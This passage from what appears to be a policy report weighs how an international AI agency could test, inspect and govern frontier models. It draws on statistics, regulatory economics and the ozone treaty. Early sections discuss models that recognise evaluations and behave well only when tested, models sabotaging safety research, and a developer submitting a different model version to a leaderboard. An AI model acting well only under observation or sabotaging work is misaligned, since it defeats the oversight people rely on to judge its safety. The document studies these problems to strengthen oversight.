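Rule-makers could also adopt an earlier trigger. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) from IDAIS, a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, recommends early-warning thresholds. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while one above them would need much stronger evidence of safety.

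For rare but serious failures, a limit has to be a failure rate. For example, a rule might allow a model to sabotage its user's work in at most 1 task in 10,000. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100 takes about 300 runs without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in all to support the 1 in 10,000 limit.

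Good models can also fail this requirement. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks is ten times safer than the limit, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. Rule-makers should decide beforehand what happens after one failure. Otherwise developers will be tempted to repeat the test until they get a series with no failures.

Thirty thousand runs is a practical number for automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks. Making the runs independent is harder. If a tester repeats 300 scenarios a hundred times each and the model responds the same way every time, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 would.

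A model that can tell when it is being tested weakens the calculation further. If it recognises nine runs out of ten and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean runs are evidence of its ordinary conduct, and they support a limit of about 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every run, no number of runs is enough. OpenAI added a note to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

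Finding a large difference between two conditions takes far fewer runs. With about 30 runs in each, a tester would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%. It would make sense for an agency to compare conditions first and do 30,000 runs only on models that behave alike in both.

### Writing the rule and inspecting against it

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, explains that technical standards are mostly voluntary, but policymakers can make them binding by referring to them in regulation. For test recognition, a regulation might bar developers from offering a passed test as evidence of safety unless they also show that the model behaves about equally well without signs of a test.

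Ferrara argues that ordinary training can produce a defeat device that no engineer installed, so a ban on installing one would miss the most worrying cases. A rule about the model's behaviour would cover them without requiring regulators to prove intent. Rule-makers need definitions precise enough for two laboratories to reach the same verdict on the same model, and scientists need the test method to be in an annex that they can update without a new treaty.

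The rule should also specify what developers report. Anthropic disclosed that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness inside the model were linked to a concrete choice it made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An inspector needs that estimate to know how far to discount a passing result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

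Inspectors need a procedure they can carry out without help from the researchers who invented it. They would first confirm that the model they are testing is the one on sale. Ferrara recalls that in April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama-4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. Inspectors would then run unpublished scenarios and change one cue at a time, such as the wording, the apparent identity of the user or the signs of monitoring, to see which cues alter the model's behaviour. Finally, they would compare the results with a sample of real use.

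Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), its researchers gave models acting as research assistants opportunities to sabotage safety research. They also measured how often the models recognised that they were being tested, unprompted and when asked. If inspectors used such a procedure routinely, the scientists would need the full results, including the odd ones, and a warning whenever a developer seemed to have trained a model for the test.

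When an inspection goes badly, officials have to know whether the model or the test failed. If the model sabotages the work, they can respond with anything from a repeat test to restrictions or a pause. If it behaves perfectly but recognises every scenario as a test, the test has failed and the inspector has learned very little. Without a valid test, the model stays off the market if its developer has the burden of proving it safe, as IDAIS proposes for the most capable models, but stays on sale if the regulator has to prove it dangerous.

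Scientists can help by diagnosing the failure, as long as the enforcement staff preserve the evidence and let them finish. For states that fail to enforce the rules, IDAIS suggests making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. A diagnosis that leads to trade restrictions will have to withstand much more hostile questioning than a journal article.

### Revising the rule in time

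*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit evaluator METR, reports that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the trend continues, time horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

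If a standard takes 24 months to write, model horizons double 6.7 times in that period and are about 100 times longer when it comes into force. Models that could manage an eight-hour task when drafting began would be able to manage one of about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, by the end. If the standard takes six months, horizons become only about three times longer.

The estimate is fairly robust to errors in the human task times behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% change would put the 24-month figure between about 67 and 170 times. A test built for short tasks could easily miss what a model does in the twentieth week of a long one, though a horizon 100 times longer does not make a model 100 times more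 dangerous.

Fort reports that the main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start a revision sooner. Fort also expects a trade-off between speed and legitimacy, because a small group of like-minded countries can respond faster than a globally inclusive one but has a weaker claim to speak for everyone.

An international body could avoid some of this trade-off if all its members agreed on the duty and the acceptable risk, and its technical staff revised the tests every few months. Inspectors would tell the staff which tests had stopped distinguishing between models. But a harder test can take a product off the market even if the acceptable risk stays the same, so the staff would in effect be making rules. Members might reasonably want a short period to object before a new test took effect.

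### Keeping the research honest

The finding about test recognition would embarrass an agency that had already certified models, because it would cast doubt on every earlier pass. The agency's managers might want to soften the finding, and several safeguards could make that harder.

With separate chains of command, the head of research would report to the agency's director or governing board, and the head of enforcement could request a study but not edit it. People other than the scientists who designed a test would also judge whether it still worked. This separation would cause some delay, and probably some friction over whose work comes first.

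A protected budget would stop managers from cutting a project after an awkward result. Frazier considers stable funding, expertise and independence essential to research on risks. IDAIS wants money for verification research to come from a wide range of governments and philanthropists, so that no single funder can steer it. Member states could fix research's share of an agency's budget for several years at a time, although they could still underfund the whole agency.

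Outside review can catch errors that everyone inside an institution shares. The Volkswagen case is a good argument for it. According to Ferrara, outside researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency then used its legal power to act.

But reviewers should not have a veto. Outside specialists, nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, companies and civil society groups all commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but its writers kept full discretion over the content. That report makes no policy recommendations, so an agency's reviewers would face more pressure if a product's release depended on the finding. They would also need more information than the report's reviewers had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside assessments of AI companies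 based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Under a system of recorded dissent, a scientist who disagreed with a finding could attach a written objection to the file, and the official who made the decision would have to answer it in writing. A company's lawyers would quote the objection in a dispute, which might make scientists reluctant to write one. But without a record, the governing board might never learn that half of the laboratory's scientists distrusted a test.

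Staff rotation is meant to keep inspectors from growing too close to a company and researchers from growing too attached to a method, but it sacrifices expertise. Frazier attributes much of the reputation of the insurers' crash-test institute to a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists, who have worked there for decades on average. An AI agency could rotate people between companies and projects while keeping them in the same profession, and have someone other than the inventor re-examine each important test.

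The agency could also have a duty to publish its research by a deadline, including null results and tests that did not work. Managers who wanted a delay would have to give a written reason. At a minimum, the agency should publish the number of runs and failures, because nobody can calculate the 3/*n* limit without *n*. Companies do not always disclose even *n*. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card omitted the number of test items for an internal benchmark on hallucinations (false statements that models make up).

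### Publication and secrecy

A duty to publish conflicts with the need to keep some tests secret. Crash-test protocols can be public because designing a car to pass them makes it stronger, but seeing the answers to a test doesn't make a model safer. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to public tests leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, the company's model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

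Companies also have secrets to protect. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them significantly. Readers therefore know how much the findings depend on redacted evidence, but they can't check that evidence themselves.

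This problem would be worse for an integrated agency than for a research institute. Frazier expects an international research body to publish freely because it would have no trade secrets or state secrets to protect. An agency that also inspected companies would hold many such secrets, and its scientists would have to respect the confidentiality its inspectors had promised. On the other hand, scientists outside the agency might never see the evidence at all.

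Even full access to a model's weights and training logs might not settle whether the model is safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and argues that disclosure works well against ordinary trade secrets but loses its effectiveness once a system can game its own evaluation. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of the six cases.

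A workable compromise would be to publish the method, run counts, results and any dissent, but keep the scenarios secret. A second laboratory, preferably in a country with different interests, could repeat the test with full access and publish whether it got the same result. Tests go out of date quickly, so the agency could release old scenarios within a year or two. But developers might train later models on them, and those models could learn what the agency's tests look like. Some scenarios might therefore have to stay in an archive open only to accredited laboratories.

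## Theory: incentives when one agency studies a risk and regulates it

Rules on budgets, dissent and publication protect research only if the people inside an agency have reasons to follow them. Economists and legal scholars have modelled those reasons since the 1980s. Their models derive conclusions from assumptions but don't measure how large the effects are in practice, and economists did not develop the main ones with an international AI body in mind. Some models support keeping scientists and rule-makers together and others support separating them, usually because they differ in one or two assumptions that a designer can check.

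### Who decides when only the laboratory knows

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows the facts picks the option she likes best. If only her subordinate knows them, she does better by approving his proposal than by choosing blindly, as long as their aims are not too far apart.

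Suppose the superior is a rule-maker and the subordinate a laboratory. The rule-maker learns the facts with probability *p* and the laboratory with probability *q*. The rule-maker's favourite option is worth *V* to her, and on average the laboratory's favourite gives her a fraction α of that. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*V*

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 80%, the rule-maker makes her own choice in 10% of cases and approves the laboratory's proposal in 72%, so the laboratory decides most cases even though it has no vote. In the other 18%, nobody knows enough to act.

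The rule-maker could hire experts of her own and raise *p* to 60%, which would cut the laboratory's share to 32% but also give the laboratory less reason to work. If the laboratory values getting its preferred option at *W*, its gain from a small increase in *q* is proportional to (1 − *p*)*W*, which falls from 0.9*W* to 0.4*W*. If the laboratory had the formal right to decide, its gain would instead be proportional to (1 − β*p*)*W*, where β is the fraction of *W* it receives when the rule-maker's preferred option is chosen. With β at one half and *p* still at 60%, this equals 0.7*W*. Scientists who have the right to decide therefore work harder, but the rule-maker has to accept some choices she would not have made.

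In the model, it is therefore better to join the functions, provided that the scientists have some real power. Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate. Deciding whether a test is still valid might be one such decision, but setting the acceptable level of risk is not. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision later, but only with great difficulty. A period for member states to object to a new test would work in much the same way.

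A subordinate laboratory may withhold early results from the rule-maker even when both belong to the same institution. The results would help the rule-maker to investigate, but a better-informed rule-maker is more likely to overrule the laboratory, so the laboratory gains by sharing them only if β is greater than *q*. In the example, β is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, so the laboratory does not share. In the basic model, a laboratory with the right to decide never loses by sharing.

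### Whether anyone does the research

Public officials tend to do too little research, according to Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*. An official bears most of the cost in time and effort, while the public receives nearly all the benefit of a better decision. The official's incentive is

research payoff − default payoff

The research payoff is what an official expects from the decision if she studies the question further, and the default payoff is what she expects if she stops now. When no finding could change the decision, the difference is zero. This is also an argument for combining research and regulation, since a laboratory has less incentive to do research if a regulator can ignore its results. Legislators are often said to give agencies broad powers because of their expertise, but Stephenson adds that having those powers may be part of why agencies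 became expert.

The same reasoning implies that a perfectly obedient agency may be poorly informed. In Stephenson's example, the benefit of a new rule is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The agency puts the cost of the rule at 40 and the legislature puts it at 60. The legislature could get exactly the decisions it wants by imposing a burden of 20 on the agency for adopting the rule. But the agency has the strongest reason to do research when the burden is 10, because it then expects adoption to break even and a finding could tip its decision either way. Knowing the exact benefit is worth 8 to the agency with no burden, 12.5 with a burden of 10, and 8 again with a burden of 20. The legislature therefore has to accept some decisions it disagrees with in order to have a better-informed agency.

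Rules of evidence have a similar effect. *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law* (Stephenson, 2008) argues that a court can encourage an agency to do research by forbidding it to act without supporting evidence. So if governments made an AI authority prove that a model was dangerous before acting against it, the authority would have a reason to build a good laboratory, at least if it could realistically meet the standard.

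### How much a laboratory can tell a rule-maker

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of an expert who has information a decision-maker needs but cannot prove that it is true. Here the expert is a laboratory and the decision-maker is a rule-maker. In the standard case, the danger *d* of a system is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule-maker wants a rule of strictness *d*, and the laboratory wants *d* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the rule's actual strictness and the strictness that side wants.

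If the rule-maker took exact figures at face value, the laboratory would add *b* to every one. The rule-maker knows this, so she can't rely on exact figures, and only broad categories remain believable. The largest number of distinct messages is the smallest integer that is at least

−1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/*b*)

The table compares the rule-maker's average loss with her loss if she knew nothing, which counts as 100%.

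| Bias *b* | Distinct messages | Loss if the laboratory advises | Loss if the laboratory decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 75% |

With a bias of 0.05, the three messages cover dangers from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The rule-maker sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A laboratory that finds a danger of 0.13 wants a strictness of 0.18. This is halfway between the two lower rules, so the laboratory is indifferent between the first two messages, which is why the boundary between them is at 0.13.

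The top category covers more than half the scale, so a laboratory with a reputation for caution is least able to be precise about the most dangerous systems, where precision probably matters most. With a bias of 0.25, only one message is left, and the rule-maker learns nothing from it.

Separation is harmful here if it makes the scientists' aims diverge from the rule-maker's. Scientists in a separate institute answer to different funders and colleagues, and may come to want different rules. If their bias grew from 0.01 to 0.05, they would have three messages instead of seven. Moving them to another building would not by itself increase their bias, and the aims of two units in one agency can also diverge. The table also shows that the rule-maker would do better to hand over the decision than to take advice, even with a bias of 0.25. Above about 0.29, she would do better to keep the decision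 and make it without advice. This comparison is too favorable to the laboratory, because the model assumes that the laboratory knows the danger exactly.

The incentives change if the laboratory can prove what it found. Aghion and Tirole call such information hard, and call information that others have to take on trust soft. The number of failures in a series of recorded runs is fairly hard evidence, while an expert's judgement that a model probably recognised the test is soft. If the records are confidential, even the number of failures is soft information for governments that are not allowed to see them.

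### Work that is hard to measure

An agency that does both research and inspections has to divide its staff's time between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this kind of problem with a dispute about teachers' pay. If a school rewards teachers for test scores, they will spend more time on the basic skills the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the school can't measure.

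In an AI agency, inspections are easy to count and good research is not. Let *B*₁ be the value of an extra hour of inspection and *B*₂ the value of an extra hour of research. Let *k* be the hours of research that staff give up for each extra hour of inspection. If only inspections can earn a reward, the best reward for them is proportional to

*B*₁ − *kB*₂

and it shrinks further as the measurement gets noisier or the staff more averse to risk. If an hour of inspection is worth 10, an hour of research is worth 8 and *k* is one half, the result is 6. If each hour of inspection displaces a full hour of research, it falls to 2. If research is worth 12, it is negative, and the agency should avoid rewarding inspections at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary can be best even though the other task is easy to measure.

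The alternative in the paper's model is to give the two kinds of work to different people. One person does the tasks that are easiest to measure and has strong incentives, and another does the rest with weaker ones. Both work for the same employer, so the model does not require separate institutions, although people often read it as an argument for them. One institution can separate the two functions internally, as long as the research unit has its own budget and nobody judges its staff by the number of inspections. This approach also requires tasks that can be divided, but model evaluations serve both research and verification.

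The legal scholar Eric Biber applied similar reasoning to public agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), arguing that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and get in the way of their main mission. Congress can give a neglected goal to another agency, but the conflict between the goals then becomes a conflict between agencies, which somebody still has to settle. For an AI body, that task would probably fall to the conference of member states, which is poorly suited to deciding whether inspectors may use an unfinished test.

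### Capture

Capture happens when a company sways the officials who are supposed to control it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes two ways a company can do this: bribes and the prospect of a lucrative job. Job offers seem the more likely danger in AI, because AI companies want to hire the scientists who can test frontier models. A laboratory may therefore be more exposed to capture than an inspectorate staffed by lawyers.

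Suppose an official has evidence that would cost a company *S*. The company would give up to *S* for silence, but secret favours are wasteful, so the official receives only a fraction *f* of it. A government that wants an honest report must make honesty worth

*w* ≥ *fS*

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can make capture harder. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that each regulator then has only part of the information about the company, which makes its corrupt bargain with the company less efficient. This lowers *f* in the inequality. If the stake is 100 and *f* drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the reward needed for honesty drops from 50 to 20.

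Hiriart and colleagues add that an agency that monitors a company both before and after accidents can spread favours over more occasions, which reduces the total waste. If passing on a favour of size *x* wastes *x*²/10, one favour of 10 wastes 10, while two favours of 5 waste 5 in total. A separate accident investigator interrupts this relationship and may also uncover the earlier deal. This is an argument for keeping the officials who clear an AI model for release out of any investigation into harm the model later causes.

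Both models divide monitoring, rather than separating scientists from regulators. A laboratory helps against capture in this way only if it can examine the company's AI models itself. Inspectors who hide a bad result then risk having the scientists' results contradict them. A technical support organisation that sees only what the regulator passes on adds very little protection.

Splitting authority between regulators also has costs. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that two regulators are less efficient than one, although they also reduce the profit a company makes from its private knowledge. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) finds that two regulators who do not fully coordinate monitor a company more but demand less of it in results, which would suit an AI company with a large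 compliance department.

### Rival advocates

Governments could pay people to argue each side instead of trying to make a laboratory neutral. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why this might produce more information. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to tighten the rules for a model, relax them or leave them alone. Investigating either side costs *K* and finds evidence with probability *x*. The regulator can base investigators' rewards only on the decision.

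A single investigator who finds evidence on both sides leaves the rules unchanged, and so does one who never looked. Looking at the second side raises the chance of a change from *x* to only 2*x*(1 − *x*), because the new evidence may cancel the old. To make the second investigation worthwhile, the reward for a change must be at least

*K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

With two rival advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, the reward for each need only be

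*K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

If *x* is 0.4, the single investigator needs a reward of 12.5*K* and each advocate about 4.2*K*. On average, the regulator pays the single investigator 6*K*, or the advocates 2*K* in total. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no reward will get the single investigator to look at both sides.

This favours separate institutions, with one body looking for dangers, another looking for evidence of safety, and a rule-maker who does neither. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward good evidence, and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts. Separation is also relevant to regulatory capture. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a regulator who may side with the industry, and a hearing at which watchdog groups can try to change the proposed rule.

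But an advocate is an expert with a large bias, and in Crawford and Sobel's model such an expert conveys nothing. The two results are compatible only because advocates bring evidence that others can check. Rival laboratories would therefore suit questions about recorded behaviour better than questions that depend on private judgement. They would also need similar resources, but a company defending its own model will usually have more money and better access than the laboratory challenging it.

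### Many governments, weak penalties and well-informed companies

Most of these models have one superior who wants to know the truth. An international body would answer to many governments, and Aghion and Tirole briefly consider the case where several superiors share the benefit of a good decision equally. Each has less reason to investigate, because the others receive most of the gain. Suppose one government on its own would learn the facts in half of all cases, the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort, and the laboratory's own effort stays the same. With ten governments, each learns the facts in under 4% of cases, and at least one does in about 31%. Even 31% is optimistic, because it counts the whole group as informed when any member is, and a government might not share what it knows.

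Member states with similar interests would mostly approve whatever the agency's staff proposed, so scientists inside the agency could hold much real authority that no treaty gave them. If the governments' interests conflicted, each would have more reason to check the facts and use a veto, while a clever agency head might play them off against each other.

Some of these governments would also host the inspected companies, and might prefer not to know about the risks. Stephenson warns that making an agency more responsive to its superior helps only if the superior wants the right things. A member state could thus capture the agency by offering money, staff or a future post. Separating the laboratory from the inspectorate gives little protection if the same government pays for both.

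Weak penalties reduce the incentive to do research. In Stephenson's example, knowing the exact benefit of a rule was worth up to 12.5 to the agency. If member states acted on only one recommendation in five, it would be worth up to 2.5. But a company that expects no serious penalty also has little reason to corrupt anyone, since *S* is small. In an international body without strong powers, scientists are therefore more likely to lose interest in the research than to be corrupted. The case for separating research from regulation gets stronger as the penalties do. A finding that could lead to a chip embargo would call for much more separation than one that leads to a published report.

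The main difficulty for all the theoretical models is how much the companies know. If a developer can investigate its frontier AI model and the agency can't, the developer becomes the informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, and the agency ends up approving the developer's proposals. The agency also can't rely on the developer's unproven assurances, which may carry no information because the developer's bias is likely to be large. The regulator needs confirmatory research from its own staff or a separate institute, and the choice between them matters little until it has that research. A separate institute can do the job only if it has legal access to the AI models and the regulator has a duty to respond to its findings.

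## Comparisons across many agencies and treaties

Researchers have compared many institutions to see whether some structures work better than others. Nobody seems to have compared safety agencies that have their own laboratories with otherwise similar agencies that don't, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about an AI institution.

### American regulators with other duties

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, started from three disasters that commentators had blamed on regulators with conflicting missions: the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. To find out whether such regulators generally do worse, Carrigan used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Part of each score measured how far a programme had achieved its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Carrigan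 matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores within each agency, giving larger programmes more weight.

| Type of agency | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56 |
| Regulation and other duties | 38 | 48 |

After adjustment for budgets and political leanings, the mixed agencies scored 9.5 points below the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17 points. They did equally badly at both kinds of work, averaging 49 on their regulatory programmes and 48 on the rest. This doesn't quite fit the theory of competing tasks, which predicts neglect of one kind of work rather than both. Employees of mixed agencies were slightly less likely to be sure how their work related to their agency's goals. This confusion explains some of the gap, but the mixed agencies still scored lower after Carrigan adjusted for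 it.

The "other duties" included research and development, but also grants, loans, purchasing and direct services, and the main result groups them all together. An agency counted as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type. Research done purely to support regulation, such as testing reactor parts for the licensing staff, would not make an agency mixed unless the budget office scored it as a separate programme. Some of the 11 agencies classed as only regulating may therefore have laboratories.

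Carrigan also tested whether agencies that combine research with any other kind of work do worse. They scored 0.7 points higher, with an interval from about 8 points lower to 9 points higher. Many of these agencies regulate nobody, so the test is of little use for judging agencies that both regulate and do research. Still, it gives no sign that research is the duty that causes problems.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, and suggests this was largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. An agency that must both promote and regulate an industry faces this conflict. Research could create a milder version if an AI agency's scientists asked a developer for voluntary access to a model while the agency's inspectors were preparing a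 case against that developer. A legal right of access would remove much of this conflict, because the scientists would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

The scores do not measure safety. A reviewer for the Cato Institute noted that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while efficiently destroying an industry. A timid regulator could presumably also score well by setting itself easy goals. The scores also seem politically biased. Under President George W. Bush, agencies with more conservative reputations did better, and the difference in reputation between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior was worth about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing functions. Carrigan corrected for this, but the correction relied on a survey of experts' opinions about each agency or its parent department.

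### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling in the United States when the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire in April 2010. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. Critics concluded that combining leasing and revenue collection with regulation had made the agency lenient, and within about a month the Interior Secretary announced that he would split it into three. Carrigan's history of the agency only partly supports the critics' explanation.

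The revenue collectors can't have had much influence on the safety inspectors, because the two groups worked far apart. In 2008 more than half of the accounting staff were in Colorado and more than two-thirds of the engineers and investigators were in Louisiana. Their usual problem was too little contact. When an oil company corrected its production figures, for example, the offshore staff did not tell the colleagues who checked its payments.

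Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, and development did take priority over safety. Carrigan attributes that priority mainly to political pressure and public opinion, which would have affected a separate safety agency too. The government had combined leasing and safety in 1982 to address problems with the earlier split between two agencies, which a congressional committee said had caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

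The agency's origins also show the risk of asking scientists to do enforcement. Until 1982, the US Geological Survey, a research organisation, collected the oil royalties. An independent commission found that it often failed to collect what companies owed and could not stop them from taking oil without reporting it, which cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. The commission blamed the Survey's scientific focus and wanted financial professionals to take over. An AI institution that expected its researchers to run inspections as a side task might well have similar problems.

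The scientists at the new agency also had little power. They worked inside the regulator, but nobody had a duty to respond to them. After the spill, some of them said managers had given too little weight to their findings on environmental risks when deciding which areas to lease.

### Scientists in environmental treaties

Treaty bodies resemble an international AI institution more closely than American agencies do, and there are a fair number of them. *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* (Haas, 2018) cites counts of 140 global environmental assessments since 1977 and more than 32 international science panels. But no common score exists for them, so researchers have mostly compared a few cases in depth.

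In a book published in 2000, Steinar Andresen, Tora Skodvin, Arild Underdal and Jørgen Wettestad compared five international regimes, meaning the rules and procedures through which states manage a common problem. The regimes deal with whaling, the ozone layer, climate change, pollution of the North Sea and acid rain in Europe. The book examines how far governments followed scientific advice, and how much this depended on how each regime connected its scientists to its negotiators. Its subtitle, *Between Integrity and Involvement*, refers to the tension that scientists are easier to trust when they keep their distance from negotiations, but know what the negotiators need when they take part.

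Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, looked back at the five cases and added biodiversity. Of the global regimes, only the ozone regime had made decisions that followed the scientists' advice. They concluded that the design of a scientific committee matters but is "seldom decisive". It matters more whether the problem is *benign*, with little political conflict and fairly certain science, or *malign*, with governments deeply divided.

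Whaling shows that a close connection between scientists and regulators can achieve little. The International Whaling Commission has had its own scientific committee since 1951, but in 1982 its members banned commercial whaling even though the committee had recommended a more selective approach. The members disagreed about whether people should kill whales at all, which could not be settled by estimating whale numbers. In the biodiversity regime, scientists agree that the losses are severe, but the losses have continued.

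Six cases are too few to separate the effect of design from the other differences between problems such as whaling and ozone depletion. The argument is also partly circular. Andresen and colleagues classify ozone depletion as benign partly because its scientific panels reached a consensus. If a good panel can make a problem more benign, comparing benign problems with malign ones will hide some of the panel's influence.

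They conclude that scientists need autonomy while producing their findings, and that governments need some involvement when the findings become advice. Governments of poorer countries often see "autonomous" science as work done by rich countries for rich countries, and ask for political control at the advice stage. An AI institution would probably face the same demand, since so much of the expertise is in a few countries.

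### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

American scientists warned in 1974 that some industrial gases could destroy ozone. Governments adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in 1985. Two years later, after scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, governments added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

The protocol requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Three expert panels supply this information. One reviews the state of the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and the third the available technologies and their costs. The third panel matters a great deal because governments find it much easier to ban a chemical when engineers can tell them what to use instead. The panels' main findings go into a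 short joint report for the member states.

The members can then tighten the timetable for any substance the treaty already covers, through a procedure called an *adjustment*. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every member within months without ratification, including any that voted against it. Adding a new substance takes an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it.

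Governments have therefore agreed in advance to let a conference decide how strict an existing rule should be, but not what else to regulate. Under a similar AI treaty, members could use an adjustment to lower the threshold at which a model needs testing, but would need an amendment to regulate a kind of system that the treaty did not mention. This would avoid much of the delay that makes AI standards go out of date before they take effect.

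The ozone regime has no laboratory of its own. Its panels assess research done mostly by national agencies and universities. Andresen and colleagues think the panels helped strengthen the rules, but they also list several advantages unrelated to institutional design. Few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were easily available. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay for it, and the United States pushed for strict limits. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no safe substitute is available.

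### The emissions that nobody reported

The best-known breach of the ozone treaty came to light outside its compliance system. The treaty's members had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam, and their reports to the secretariat suggested that they had. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since 2012.

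The team worked this out from the air. If *C* is the amount of gas in the atmosphere, *E* the yearly emissions and τ the average time the gas survives, then

yearly change in *C* = *E* − *C*/τ

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime (τ) of about 50 years, so the amount in the air would fall by about 2% a year if emissions stopped. It falls more slowly than that because old foam and refrigerators still leak, but the leaks should shrink as the old equipment disappears. Instead, the decline slowed. The team thought changes in air circulation could have caused some of the slowdown but not all of it, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

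In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The team could not locate the rest because too few monitoring stations were near other possible sources. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted foam manufacturers in China, some of which said they were using CFC-11.

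The treaty's members asked their expert panels to look into the causes, and the Chinese authorities inspected factories and acted against illegal producers. Later measurements showed that emissions had fallen again by 2019, though no treaty body had imposed a penalty.

The treaty checked compliance mainly through figures that governments supplied, and those figures were wrong. Scientists found the problem with their own instruments, without anyone's permission to inspect. This is good evidence for keeping some research outside the institution that certifies compliance. It is weaker evidence for cutting off contact between outside researchers and the institution, because the scientists' finding had more effect once the treaty's members took it up.

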